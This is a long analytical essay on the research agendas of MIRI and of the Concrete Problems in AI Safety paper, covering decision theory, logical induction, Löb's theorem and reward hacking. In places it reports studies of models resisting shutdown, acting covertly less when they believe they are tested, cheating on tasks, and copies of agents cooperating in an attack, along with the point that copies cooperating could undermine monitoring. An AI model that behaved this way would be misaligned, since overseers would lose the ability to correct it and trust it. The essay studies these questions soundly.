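Conflicting instructions may not fully explain why models resist shutdown. Palisade found that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put instructions that are supposed to take priority. Models also resisted more when told they would never run again, which adds no conflict between instructions. However, a model playing the part of a threatened machine might respond the same way.

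*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) measures what a fine-tuned model writes about its own shutdown. One prompt asks the model to confirm that it has no objection to being shut down permanently that night. Under the grading rules, pleading, bargaining and asking for a backup count as resistance, and the judge must consider the purpose of the answer even when its tone is polite. This test can't replace Palisade's, because a model might plead for its life without editing the script, or agree to the shutdown and then edit it.

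## The theory of reasoning that MIRI put first

The indifferent agent, which builds an arm to press its own shutdown button, is reasoning badly about what its actions cause. MIRI's 2014 agenda opens with four problems about how an agent should learn, decide and reason, whatever its goal, which Soares and Fallenstein group under "highly reliable agent designs". They thought this part of the agenda offered the most questions that researchers could start on immediately. Four of the six supporting papers MIRI listed with the agenda are about it.

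### An agent that is part of its world

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to learn about an unknown environment. The learner sees one bit at a time and predicts the next. It considers every computer program that could be producing the bits, gives a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and drops any program whose output doesn't match the bits seen so far. A program 10 bits shorter than another therefore starts with about 1,000 times the weight.

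In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended this to *AIXI*, an agent that also acts. At each turn AIXI receives an observation and a reward, then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the programs that fit its history. No computer could run AIXI, because it has to consider infinitely many programs. Theorists use it as a standard of ideal behaviour for comparison with real agents.

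AIXI is separate from its environment and exchanges only observations, rewards and actions with it. Suppose it controls a robot that earns a point for each piece of old electronics it puts in a crusher. It has crushed 50 machines, and each time it received a point and another picture from its camera. The computer that runs AIXI is also old electronics. Every program AIXI considers responds to an action with another observation, so none of them describes a world in which the crusher destroys AIXI and it never observes anything again. The closest is a program that returns black pictures and no points for ever, and nothing in AIXI's experience favours that program. AIXI may well expect a 51st point for crushing its own computer, and it couldn't learn from that mistake because it would no longer be running.

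Soares and Fallenstein call the missing theory *naturalized induction*. It would define the learning task for an agent computed by its own environment. The agent should consider only worlds that contain it, but nobody knew how to specify those worlds or how to favour the simpler ones. MIRI thought this mattered for safety because an agent built to solve the wrong problem might still become superintelligent, and probably could not be aligned.

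### A copy in the prisoner's dilemma

Decision theory studies which of an agent's available actions is best. The obvious procedure is to work out what would happen after each action and choose the one with the best result. But a deterministic program will take only one of those actions, so the procedure needs an account of what "would happen" if the program took an action it won't take.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difficulty with an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. The two choose separately and can't communicate. With typical payoffs, the agent's score is:

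| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed because the agent can't physically affect it. Defecting then scores higher whatever the copy does, so the agent defects. The copy reasons the same way and also defects, so each gets 1 point. If the agent had cooperated, the copy would have too, and each would have got 3. Causal reasoning goes wrong because it compares outcomes that can't occur, in which two identical programs make different choices.

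A rule that copies always make the same choice would still need a definition of a copy. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether the other program counts as one if it is written in a different programming language, or makes the same choice only 98 per cent of the time. One answer is to treat the agent's choice as evidence about the other program's choice. At 98 per cent agreement, the expected score is 0.98 × 3 = 2.94 points for cooperating and 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08 for defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected score as long as the two programs agree more than about 71 per cent of the time.

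But an agent that treats its choices as evidence makes other mistakes. Suppose robots with failing batteries tend to return early to their chargers. A robot that reasons this way might stay out late because returning early would be evidence of a failing battery, even though staying out does nothing for the battery. MIRI wanted a theory of *logical counterfactuals*, which an agent could use to work out what other programs would do if its own program gave a different output. An agent using such a theory should take into account the link between two copies but ignore the link between returning early and having a failing battery.

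Soares and Fallenstein thought causal reasoning was probably good enough for a system to become smarter than people. This worried them because such a system could systematically act in undesirable ways even if its goals were good. They expected the problem to arise in practice wherever others base their actions on imperfect predictions of what an agent will do. They saw promise in *updateless decision theory*, a proposal by Wei Dai that does better than causal decision theory in such cases.

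### The probability of an uncomputed digit

Someone who has never worked out the 87,653rd digit of π would sensibly give a 1 in 10 probability that it is a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to show that ordinary probability theory doesn't allow that answer.

By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, the claim that it is a 7 is a mathematical truth, and a mathematical truth follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The claim must then be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which has a probability of 1. If the digit isn't a 7, the same argument gives the claim a probability of 0. The theory allows only those two probabilities, and the only way to find out which is right is to compute the digit.

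Probability theory describes a reasoner who already knows everything that follows from what it knows. It works well for uncertainty about a hidden coin, which no amount of thought would resolve, but not for uncertainty about a question that more thought would settle. The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950. If A implies B, probability theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Later writers suggested enforcing this law only after someone has proved the implication, but that leaves the probabilities before the proof unspecified.

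Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing a complicated machine. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. A reasoner may know exactly how the machine works and still not know which chute the ball will come out of. An agent is in the same position when it predicts the results of a plan or of running a piece of software. Soares and Fallenstein expect almost all of a smarter-than-human agent's reasoning to be like this, so people who rely on the agent need to know what makes such reasoning trustworthy.

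The theory also needed a set of initial probabilities that a limited reasoner could improve by thinking. Hutter and colleagues had proposed an attractive one in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that year that no program can even approximate it.

### Trusting a more capable successor

*Vingean reflection* is reasoning about an agent more capable than oneself. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict what such an agent will do. MIRI expected that people might build a moderately capable system that then improved itself or built better ones. The result would depend on how well the first system judged its own changes. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an artificial general. Engineers might verify that the drone obeys its rules of engagement, but the general has to run a whole war and will devise strategies that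 nobody has checked.

For decisions this important, a system might insist on proof, as engineers sometimes do with autopilot software. Suppose agent A acts only if a formal proof system T proves that the action is safe. A wants to build a more capable agent, B, that follows the same rule with the same T. To approve B, A might reason as follows:

1. A can't check all of B's future actions in advance. If it could, B would not be the more capable agent.
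2. A can prove something general about B's design, that B will take an action only if T proves the action safe.
3. To conclude that B will be safe, A also needs to know that any action T proves safe really is safe.
4. A accepts only what T proves, so T has to prove this about itself. For every safety claim S, T must prove "if T proves S, then S is true".

*Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules out the last step. If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T also proves S. T can therefore prove that its proofs of a claim would be correct only if it can already prove the claim. A needs this assurance for every action that B might consider, including dangerous ones such as pouring petrol on a fire. If T proved it for that action, T would also prove that pouring petrol on a fire is safe. A system that proves the assurance for every claim can prove anything,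 including that 1 = 2.

The theorem's proof resembles the puzzle about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then S is true", and assume that T proves "if T proves S, then S is true".

- If T proves L, T can also check that proof and so prove "T proves L". L and "T proves L" together give S. So if T proves L, T proves S.
- T can carry out this reasoning itself. Adding the assumption, it concludes that if T proves L, then S is true.
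- That conclusion is L, so T has now proved L.
- T can check that it has proved L, and S follows.

A consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the case in which S is a contradiction.

MIRI called A's problem the *Löbian obstacle*. A can avoid it by using a stronger system, T plus an axiom that T's proofs are sound, and giving B plain T. But B then has to give its own successor a still weaker system. If an agent starts with ten such axioms, each stating that the system below it is sound, its successors run out of them after ten generations, though a self-improving system should get stronger.

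Too much self-trust also causes problems. The Future of Life Institute's survey calls for self-trusting agents that avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the *procrastination paradox*. In that paradox, an agent has to press a button once, on any day. Each day it trusts tomorrow's version of itself to press the button, so it never does.

Löb's theorem sometimes helps. The 2014 paper on cooperation between programs that Paul Christiano co-wrote includes a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two such programs meet, if the claim "both cooperate" is provable, both will find the proof and cooperate, making the claim true. By Löb's theorem, the claim is then provable, so they do cooperate. A program that always defects can't take advantage of them, because there is no proof that it will cooperate. Copies of such a program can therefore cooperate in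 the prisoner's dilemma, provided they can read each other's code.

Soares and Fallenstein anticipated the objection that practical agents will reason with probabilities and won't need proofs. They replied that many of the obstacles carry over to early systems that combine logic and probability. By 2014 MIRI had only partial solutions, in toy models.

### What logical induction solved

MIRI's largest result on these problems came in September 2016, a few weeks after it announced its machine-learning agenda. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares worked on the result with Jessica Taylor and Andrew Critch, who had helped write the agenda.

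Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. For each mathematical claim, the reasoner buys and sells shares that are worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 10 cents means a probability of 10 per cent. Each day a theorem-prover outputs more proofs, and traders look for prices they can profit from. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

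Suppose a market prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 4 cents for one large n after another. A trader who buys 1,000 of these shares pays $40 and eventually collects about $100. If the price is 15 cents, a trader can sell 1,000 shares for $150 and pay out about $100. Traders can keep making money at either price, so a logical inductor's price has to approach 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits. If there is, a trader can use it, and the prices will come to reflect it.

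Traders don't need to understand the claims to profit. If a claim and its negation both cost 40 cents, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and is sure to receive $1. Trades like this make the reasoner's beliefs more consistent long before anyone proves or refutes the claim.

Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from such a reasoner. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, being computable and being unexploitable by any efficient trader, and proved that ten others follow. For example, logical inductors are well calibrated, and they avoid certainty about claims that nobody has proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues take this as evidence that they have captured part of good mathematical reasoning. That seems reasonable, since one simple condition implies so many of the properties, though many of them hold only in the long run.

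One of the ten is a kind of self-trust. If a logical inductor learns that it will later give a claim a probability above 95 per cent, it gives the claim at least about 95 per cent now. Löb's theorem does not block this, because the inductor's trust falls short of proof. The exceptions are paradoxical claims, such as "the price of this claim will be below 50 cents tomorrow", where the inductor can do better than its future self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a short account of the same work, describes this as "strong trust" in the inductor's own reasoning process. This trust concerns only the inductor's own later beliefs, which is much less than agent A needed. A had to trust the actions of a successor with a different design.

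The paper says logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". The algorithm combines a growing list of possible traders into one large trader. On day n it searches by brute force through possible sets of prices until it finds one at which the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The gains over all days add up to less than a dollar, so nobody can exploit the market. But the search is far too slow to be practical, and the algorithm cannot focus on the claims that matter for a decision.

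Even on a faster computer, no program could calculate, for every provable claim, how long to wait until its price is within a cent of a dollar. Such a program would make it possible to decide whether any given claim is provable, which logicians have known to be impossible since the 1930s. For the same reason, the result about π guarantees sensible prices eventually, but not for the 87,653rd digit in particular.

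Garrabrant and colleagues compare their work with Solomonoff's. Nobody can run either method, but Solomonoff's basic idea of consulting many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones is common in machine learning. They hoped that logical induction would be useful in the same way. Logical induction did less for decision theory. One of the 17 properties is to give sensible answers to questions with impossible premises, such as what would follow if a program that actually cooperates defected. They call that case "interesting but unclear".

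### The four problems in the mainstream documents

The priorities document that the Future of Life Institute attached to its open letter lists all four problems, and the institute's survey describes research projects on them. The survey says that a self-trusting agent needn't be practical, since an equivalent of AIXI would also be enlightening. It also asks whether a good decision theory needs a theory of logical counterfactuals, and whether such a decision theory would help with coordination between agents and with naturalized induction.

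None of the four is a heading in Concrete Problems. Amodei and colleagues write that MIRI had studied a few of the issues they mention (wireheading, environmental embedding and counterfactual reasoning), but "at a more philosophical level". They cite five MIRI papers there: two on logical uncertainty, one on decision theory, one on quantilizers, and one by Critch that extends Löb's theorem to programs with limited computing power. "Philosophical" suits the decision-theory paper best. Critch's paper is mathematics, and it differs from Concrete Problems in having no experiments on a learning system.

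Concrete Problems partly covers two of the problems. Its discussion of environmental embedding starts from the same fact as the AIXI example, that an agent's hardware is part of the world it acts on. Amodei and colleagues conclude that no implementation of an abstract objective can be perfectly faithful, because some sequences of actions physically replace the implementation. They apply this only to the hardware that computes the reward, whereas MIRI was also concerned with the hardware that runs the agent's reasoning.

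Amodei and colleagues cite Solomonoff's work in their section on distributional shift. A designer who worries that none of a system's hypotheses is true could let it consider all computer programs. They object that a finite amount of data can only pick out programs up to a certain length, and the program that describes nature may be longer. They do not raise MIRI's objection that the learner is part of the world it is trying to describe.

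"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also describes distributional shift as a type of counterfactual, since it concerns how a system would perform if the world were different in some way. The paper cites statistical work on causation, including Judea Pearl's. Soares and Fallenstein give Pearl's causal reasoning as an example of a method that fails when an agent faces a copy of itself. Both can be right, because asking how a speech recogniser would do on noisy recordings doesn't involve predicting another program that reasons as the recogniser does.

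Logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection appear in Concrete Problems only through those citations. MIRI's own machine-learning agenda also has no heading for any of the four problems.

### Whether trained networks need the theory

Sceptics can point out that people and trained systems handle many of these cases without a theory. Someone who has never heard of logical induction will say that a distant digit of π has one chance in ten of being a 7, and a network can learn to assign the same probability. Designers can train a robot to avoid the crusher in a simulation where crushed robots get no more reward. The Löbian obstacle applies to agents that act only on proof, and today's language models don't work that way.

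Soares and Fallenstein would accept much of this. They thought a system could become very capable without the theory, but that nobody could then say exactly what problem the system was meant to solve, or why it should be expected to solve that problem in untested situations.

The disagreement depends partly on whether anyone can recognise good behaviour, because training requires a way to score it. Anyone can score a prediction about a digit of π by computing the digit later. But in the prisoner's dilemma between copies, philosophers who agree on all the facts disagree about the right choice, so a developer has to take a side before deciding what to reward. A developer who ignores the question will still end up with a system that either cooperates or defects. This favours MIRI only slightly, because a developer could settle such cases with a simple rule, such as always referring them to a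 person, and might never need a general theory.

Events since 2025 have made some of these situations less hypothetical. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, many of them copies of one OpenAI prototype, could cooperate by writing to each other, so they did not need a theory of logical counterfactuals. The episode also complicates MIRI's example, in which cooperation between copies is the better outcome. Someone who uses one copy of a model to watch another needs the first to report the second, and a decision theory that made copies better at cooperating could make that harder.

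Safety tests partly resemble the case of the near-copy. A developer tests copies of a model to predict how it will behave after release, then decides whether to release it. In Apollo Research's 2025 experiments, OpenAI's models took fewer covert actions when led to believe that they were in a test. Whether a model should treat its choices in testing and in use as a single decision is a question for decision theory. Apollo's results don't show whether a better decision theory would have helped.

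The experiment closest to Vingean reflection is the 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, in which weaker language models often failed to oversee stronger ones in a set of games. MIRI's question of how a weaker system can trust a stronger one is therefore still open in practice. But these overseers failed because stronger models outplayed them, not because of Löb's theorem. The theorem would matter again if developers relied on the current system to prove that its successor was safe.

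## Why the authors of Concrete Problems chose these five

Amodei and his co-authors left out MIRI's theory of reasoning because they wanted problems researchers could test on the machine-learning systems of 2016. In the interview Conn published that August, Amodei said he had found useful papers on particular ways such systems fail, but they were scattered, often old, and tied to single applications. He had also read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on machines smarter than people and found their work thought-provoking, but he believed researchers should for now stick to the kinds of system they could build. He wanted to work in the "middle space" between these two bodies of writing.

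Amodei and colleagues say that informal writing by two of them inspired parts of the paper. In one of these pieces, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015), Steinhardt asks whether building AI deserves as much care as building a bridge, and whether it deserves more. He answers yes to the first question, describing machine-learning models as opaque, hard to divide into parts, fragile and poorly understood. The accuracy of one program that picked out names in text fell from 92 per cent on one dataset to 58 per cent on another that looked much like it. He tentatively answers yes to the second question, because very capable systems might do damage on a global scale.

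### Problems that researchers could test

Amodei wanted safety research to have an "empirical feedback loop", in which a researcher suspects a system has some problem, tests the system, finds that only part of the problem is there, and tries again.

The five problems were not equally ready for immediate work, since researchers had already done a good deal on safe exploration and distributional shift but much less on side effects and reward hacking. But gridworld tests of impact penalties came within two years, so the claim that people could start at once seems right.

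Readiness alone doesn't explain the choice. Researchers were also publishing on transparency and on attacks against learning systems, and Concrete Problems cites ten works on those two subjects but makes neither a main problem. The five problems also fit a scheme that sorts accidents by whether the design process goes wrong in writing the objective, evaluating it, or learning. Transparency helps people find faults at any of these points, so it has no obvious place in the scheme. That may be why it isn't a sixth problem, though Concrete Problems doesn't say so.

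The scheme makes the list look more complete than it is. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2016) called it "comprehensive (though likely non-exhaustive)" in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*. The caveat was justified, since the scheme doesn't cover a system that learns the wrong goal from a correct objective.

### Leaving out superintelligence

Much public discussion of AI accidents had been about superintelligent agents with badly specified goals. Amodei and colleagues thought this could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

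Hypothetical work can still be precise. MIRI's paper on the shutdown button is about an agent that nobody had built, but it states its assumptions exactly and works out their consequences. The cleaning robot in Concrete Problems is also hypothetical, and the paper doesn't settle what counts as a side effect or as doing nothing. MIRI's work could also be criticized because nobody could check it against a real system. If that is the real objection, it is the same as the demand for experiments, not a separate reason to avoid the topic of superintelligence.

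Amodei said in the interview that Bostrom's extreme scenarios were what the five problems would look like in a system more powerful than people. He described his disagreement with those who worried about such scenarios as "more tactical".

### Near and distant risks

Amodei and colleagues expected work on present systems to help against both short-term and long-term risks. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a summary of a discussion with him, gives his reasons in more detail. An intelligent system has to make predictions, act on them, and have complex goals. Researchers had mostly worked on the first two, using tasks with simple goals, such as winning at Go. If that continued, they might build a very capable system before they had much experience specifying what it should do. Working on goals in current systems would give them that experience.

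Amodei also wanted safety research to be worth doing as ordinary machine learning, because that would keep it grounded. He thought companies would still tend to invest too little in it, because its benefits are greater in the long run than in the short run.

The argument holds only if lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones. Amodei and Steinhardt had debated this with Yudkowsky in October 2013, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that can get people to smile only by making them happy. It does so 10,000 times, and its programmers conclude that it is safe. Once it can produce smiling faces directly, it fills the world with those instead.

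Steinhardt and Amodei objected that a system so brittle would never have become capable. Yudkowsky replied that the system understood the world well, and that the programmers had misunderstood its goal. Amodei then suggested that an AI's safety might be somewhat correlated with whether it works at all. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to work to be safe, but said that an unsafe AI could still work.

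Steinhardt accepted an important part of this in his 2015 essay. He wrote that a system that learns a false fact may notice that its predictions fail, but a system that learns the wrong values might never get such feedback from the world. Ordinary testing should therefore catch bad predictions more reliably than bad goals. This is a reason to doubt that all work on present systems will carry over to future ones, and a reason to study objectives early. Two of the five problems are about objectives.

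### Whether the problems grow

Olah described the five problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". Concrete Problems points to three trends that would make them more important: wider use of reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments, and more autonomy. Autonomy matters because a system that runs an industrial process can do harm that people have no chance to correct, while a speech recogniser that only offers a transcript can do little harm.

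The five problems probably won't all grow in the same way as systems become more capable. Better learning doesn't correct a wrong objective, and Amodei and colleagues thought an agent might need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward dangerously. But a better learner should explore more safely and misjudge fewer unfamiliar inputs, although each mistake may do more harm if the system controls more.

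Amodei seems to have expected some improvement of this sort. He told his interviewer that he was "pretty optimistic" about a cleaning robot learning what to throw away, and that the example was meant as a parable about subtler preferences. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 supports the forecast for reward hacking, the problem for which the argument was already strongest.

### What the authors left out

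| Topic | Reason the authors gave for leaving it out |
|---|---|
| Privacy, fairness, security, misuse, economic effects and policy | They were writing about accidents, which they treated as a different class of problem |
| Transparency | They listed it with the topics above and gave no separate reason |
| Formal verification of whole systems | It is often not feasible for modern machine learning |
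| MIRI's foundational theory | It is more philosophical and has little to do with modern machine learning |
| Superintelligent agents | Researchers can discuss accidents without them |
| Learned goals that differ from a correct objective | None, since the paper doesn't raise the topic |

*Concrete Problems* said that research on the topics in the first two rows had "both urgency and great promise", and some of its authors had argued for that research elsewhere. Steinhardt had named transparency as one of five research directions, along with value learning, learning from indirect evidence, formal verification, and assessing particular risks. He had also listed AI-aided cyberattacks first among possible global catastrophes. In August 2015 he discussed with Open Philanthropy whether some computer security research might need decades of work before advanced AI arrived, according to Open Philanthropy's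 *Jacob Steinhardt, Graduate Student in Artificial Intelligence, Stanford University* (2015). So the authors probably left security out to keep the paper's scope narrow, rather than overlooking it.

Accidents are hard to keep separate from the other topics. Amodei and colleagues distinguish security, where a criminal fools somebody's face-recognition system, from abuse, where a criminal trains a system to break into websites. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any criminal telling them to. The cause was an accident, but Hugging Face had to deal with it as a cyberattack.

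Fairness raises the same difficulty. In the interview, Amodei illustrated distributional shift with a Google photo app that had labelled Black people as gorillas. He explained that many of the people in its training photographs were white, and that the app should have detected that the input was unfamiliar. This is a reasonable technical diagnosis, but a team that looked only for unfamiliar inputs might never ask why its training data left so many people out.

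### An audience of machine-learning researchers

There is good evidence that the authors hoped to win over machine-learning researchers, and one could also read their choice of problems as an attempt to do so. In OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Christiano and Greg Brockman wrote that many of these researchers "have wondered just how much safety research can be done today", and hoped *Concrete Problems* would inspire more people to work on safety. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who counted four of the six authors as friends and technical advisors, recommended the work of Amodei and colleagues to anyone wondering whether the risks were tractable.

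Many in that audience were sceptical. That summer, Conn had watched researchers at four White House symposia insist on discussing only short-term issues. She also mentioned that Andrew Ng of Baidu had compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Amodei thought that critics such as Oren Etzioni had mainly objected to vagueness, because they couldn't see how anyone would work on the problem. He was pleased that the paper posed it in a form that people could "sit down and write a paper on". Etzioni said of Concrete Problems, "These are the right people asking the right questions."

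In their published statements, the authors never say that they dropped problems they believed in because those problems would have put readers off. The 2013 conversation is evidence against this explanation, because Amodei and Steinhardt were already sceptical of MIRI's approach when they spoke with MIRI's leaders. Steinhardt favoured statistical guarantees and doubted that safety had to rest on formal proof.

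Steinhardt's essay suggests the opposite. He wrote it mainly for other researchers, and it discusses global catastrophes openly, while Concrete Problems says only that the risk of larger accidents is "more difficult to gauge". The six authors may have softened the language for their readers, or settled on what they could all support. Their preference for experiments still looks sincere.

### Accidents that begin in organisations

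Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems with real failures. They argue that the original paper's vocabulary describes part of what went wrong but misses causes in companies and in how people use a system.

Raji and Dobbe treat two fatal crashes as cases of safe exploration, because Uber and Tesla were in effect testing their cars on public roads and expected them to fail sometimes. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board gave the cause as an "inadequate safety culture". In the other crash, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla could not tell the white side of a truck from the sky.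 The driver could have overridden the system but had come to rely on it too much.

Raji and Dobbe illustrate side effects with Netflix's competition to improve its film recommendations. Customers sued over the exposure of their private viewing records. Concrete Problems defines an accident in a way that assumes the harm surprises the designer. Raji and Dobbe argue that a company may instead know of a harm and accept it because it falls on other people. They also count harms that come from building a system at all, such as poorly paid work labelling disturbing images.

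Raji and Dobbe's example of scalable oversight is a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a Houston hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles instead. In 2018 doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines after regulators approved a new drug on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Watson would not have changed its advice based on four cases. Raji and Dobbe suggest that some tasks may be unsuitable for machine learning, a possibility that Concrete Problems doesn't consider.

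Amodei's team could reply that they never claimed to explain every accident, and that both cars misread what was in front of them. Better detection might have prevented either crash. Raji and Dobbe also picked cases to fit the three problems, so their examples can't show how often organisations are the main cause. But several remedies in Concrete Problems rely on a person to step in when the system is unsure, and the Tesla case shows the person may not be ready. Concrete Problems also says accidents matter partly because they could cause a "justified loss of trust" in automated systems, and people lose trust after a fatal crash whether the software or the managers caused it.

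Two of the six authors, Schulman and Steinhardt, later worked with Hendrycks and Carlini on a broader list. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) named four problems "ready for research", including monitoring (identifying hazards) and external safety (reducing hazards in deployment). It kept readiness as a criterion but included some of what the 2016 paper had set aside.

### Choosing problems that allow progress

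MIRI's first reaction was friendly. In its newsletter that summer, which the Future of Life Institute reposted, it called the paper "a very promising new AI safety research agenda". The same issue reported that participants in a MIRI colloquium had built safety tests for OpenAI's Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for learning agents. The newsletter's praise is slight evidence that MIRI agreed about priorities, but its decision a few weeks later to spend about half its time on machine learning is better evidence that it took this kind of work seriously.

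Yudkowsky was much harsher six years later. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that almost everyone in AI safety was working on problems where they could appear to succeed and publish a paper, rather than making progress on the problems he expected to kill people. His complaint was about the whole field, but it applies directly to *Concrete Problems*, which included only problems that were ready for experiments.

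Choosing a problem because progress is possible can be sensible. Suppose one problem accounts for 5 per cent of the danger and a team has a 20 per cent chance of solving it, while another accounts for 60 per cent and the team has a 1 per cent chance. On average, work on the first removes 1 per cent of the danger and work on the second 0.6 per cent. Doubling the team's chance with the second problem to 2 per cent would make it the better choice, and nobody in 2016 could estimate such chances to within a factor of two.

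The criterion has a weakness that Yudkowsky had described in 2013. Some failures might appear only once a system is far more capable than anything researchers have tested, as with the AI that turns from happiness to smiling faces. A researcher who waits until such a failure is ready for experiment may wait too long. Amodei would presumably answer that weaker systems show early versions of the same failures. The 2025 experiments on cheating and concealment give this view some support, because by then researchers could study behaviour that was purely hypothetical in 2016, but they can't show that every dangerous failure will have an early version.

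## Why MIRI chose its problems and what critics said

MIRI also wanted problems that researchers could start on at once, but with mathematics rather than experiments. Soares explained in *MIRI's Approach* (MIRI, July 2015) that MIRI looked for such problems by asking what people would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for instance if they had enormous computing power and a very simple goal.

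### Problems that remain when the task gets easier

Suppose somebody has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants to program it to make as much diamond as possible. The program has to model the world, predict what each plan would lead to, and rank the results by how much diamond they contain. Soares thought nobody knew how to write such a program.

He compared the diamond task with answering questions about pictures. If an indestructible box showed the pictures and scored the answers, a program like AIXI could find the highest-scoring answers, given unlimited computing power. Researchers therefore had an exact description of what a practical program approximates. The diamond task has no such score. The program has to solve the problem of ontology identification to find the diamond in its own model of the world, and researchers couldn't specify how to do that even with unlimited computing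 power.

MIRI chose problems that nobody knew how to solve even in principle, whereas most AI researchers, on this account, were looking for practical ways to do what they already knew how to do in principle.

Soares illustrated the value of such work with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing machine had to be a hoax, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and moves in chess don't. The machine was a hoax, but Poe was wrong about what machines could do. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfect chess by searching the tree of possible moves. The full search is far too slow, and it took another 46 years for a practical program, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion. Soares argued that someone who understood chess only as well as Poe did wasn't ready to start writing a practical program.

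MIRI then kept only the problems that allowed productive mathematical work straight away, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that people could not safely leave to a machine. In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein added that a solution should help people build aligned systems in particular, not just intelligent ones.

### Testing the criteria

Soares's main claim was that solutions to such problems would be useful whatever design advanced AI had. The chess example gives this only limited support. Chess programs search trees of moves, so Shannon's theory described something inside them. But an engineer might learn very little about a particular neural network from a theory of ideal reasoning, even one that covered every possible reasoner.

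Soares also cited Turing and Church on computation and Kolmogorov on probability. These are successes chosen with hindsight, and a fair test would also count the formal theories that nobody found a use for. Soares conceded that neural-network researchers could probably have got quite far without probability theory, though they would have lacked a way to tell when an algorithm works and when it fails. That seems a good reason to want theory, but it does not show that a safe system is impossible without it.

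MIRI was plainly right that its problems were neglected, since its research team had three people in 2015. But neglect makes an extra researcher more valuable only if the problem matters, and other researchers may have stayed away because they doubted that these problems mattered.

It is less clear whether these problems were specific to alignment. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded to some people like general AI research, and that progress on them might help people build intelligent systems of any kind. They expected that progress to help aligned systems much more, but had no way to measure either effect.

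The argument against delegation is better than it first appears. Soares and Fallenstein held that somebody has to state the right problem first. This was their answer to the objection that even a deceitful machine could be useful, because people can check a mathematical proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Before probability theory existed, for example, a person who asked a machine for good ways to revise their confidence in a claim would have had trouble judging its reply.

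### What this approach left out

MIRI left economics and law off its lists because it did almost nothing but technical research. It chose its researchers for their skill in mathematics and computer science, not for forecasting or "political acumen". Soares still thought the other work mattered. He wrote that knowing how to build the right system is useless if nobody builds it, and that short-term incentives to cut corners made this a problem of global coordination.

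Soares and Fallenstein called program verification "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable software, but they omitted it because many people were already working on it. The same reasoning would exclude most computer security.

Experiments on the systems of 2015 did not suit Soares's question well, because a fault in a neural network might disappear with more computing power. He also wanted unusually high confidence in a superintelligent agent before anyone began testing it.

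The question's assumption of unlimited computing power may help to explain a gap in both of MIRI's lists. A program that finds its plans by brute force, using a goal its programmers wrote down, has no goal learned in training. Someone who assumes unlimited computing power is therefore unlikely to think of a robot that learns the goal "door" when its designers meant "bin".

### A second agenda

In May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced that Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch, half of its research team, would spend most of their time for at least a year studying what happens if methods like those of current machine learning produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI is a system that matches people at general reasoning. This question was narrower than the 2014 agenda, which had taken no position on what AGI would look like or when it would arrive. Progress in deep learning had since suggested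 that fairly simple methods could be very powerful.

In a talk that MIRI posted in 2017, Taylor named three assumptions behind the new work: future systems would resemble present ones in many ways, AGI might arrive within a couple of decades, and people should build systems that carry out particular tasks. She wasn't confident that all three were true. But an early arrival can be worth studying even if it's unlikely, because researchers would have done less safety work by then and each additional piece would make more difference.

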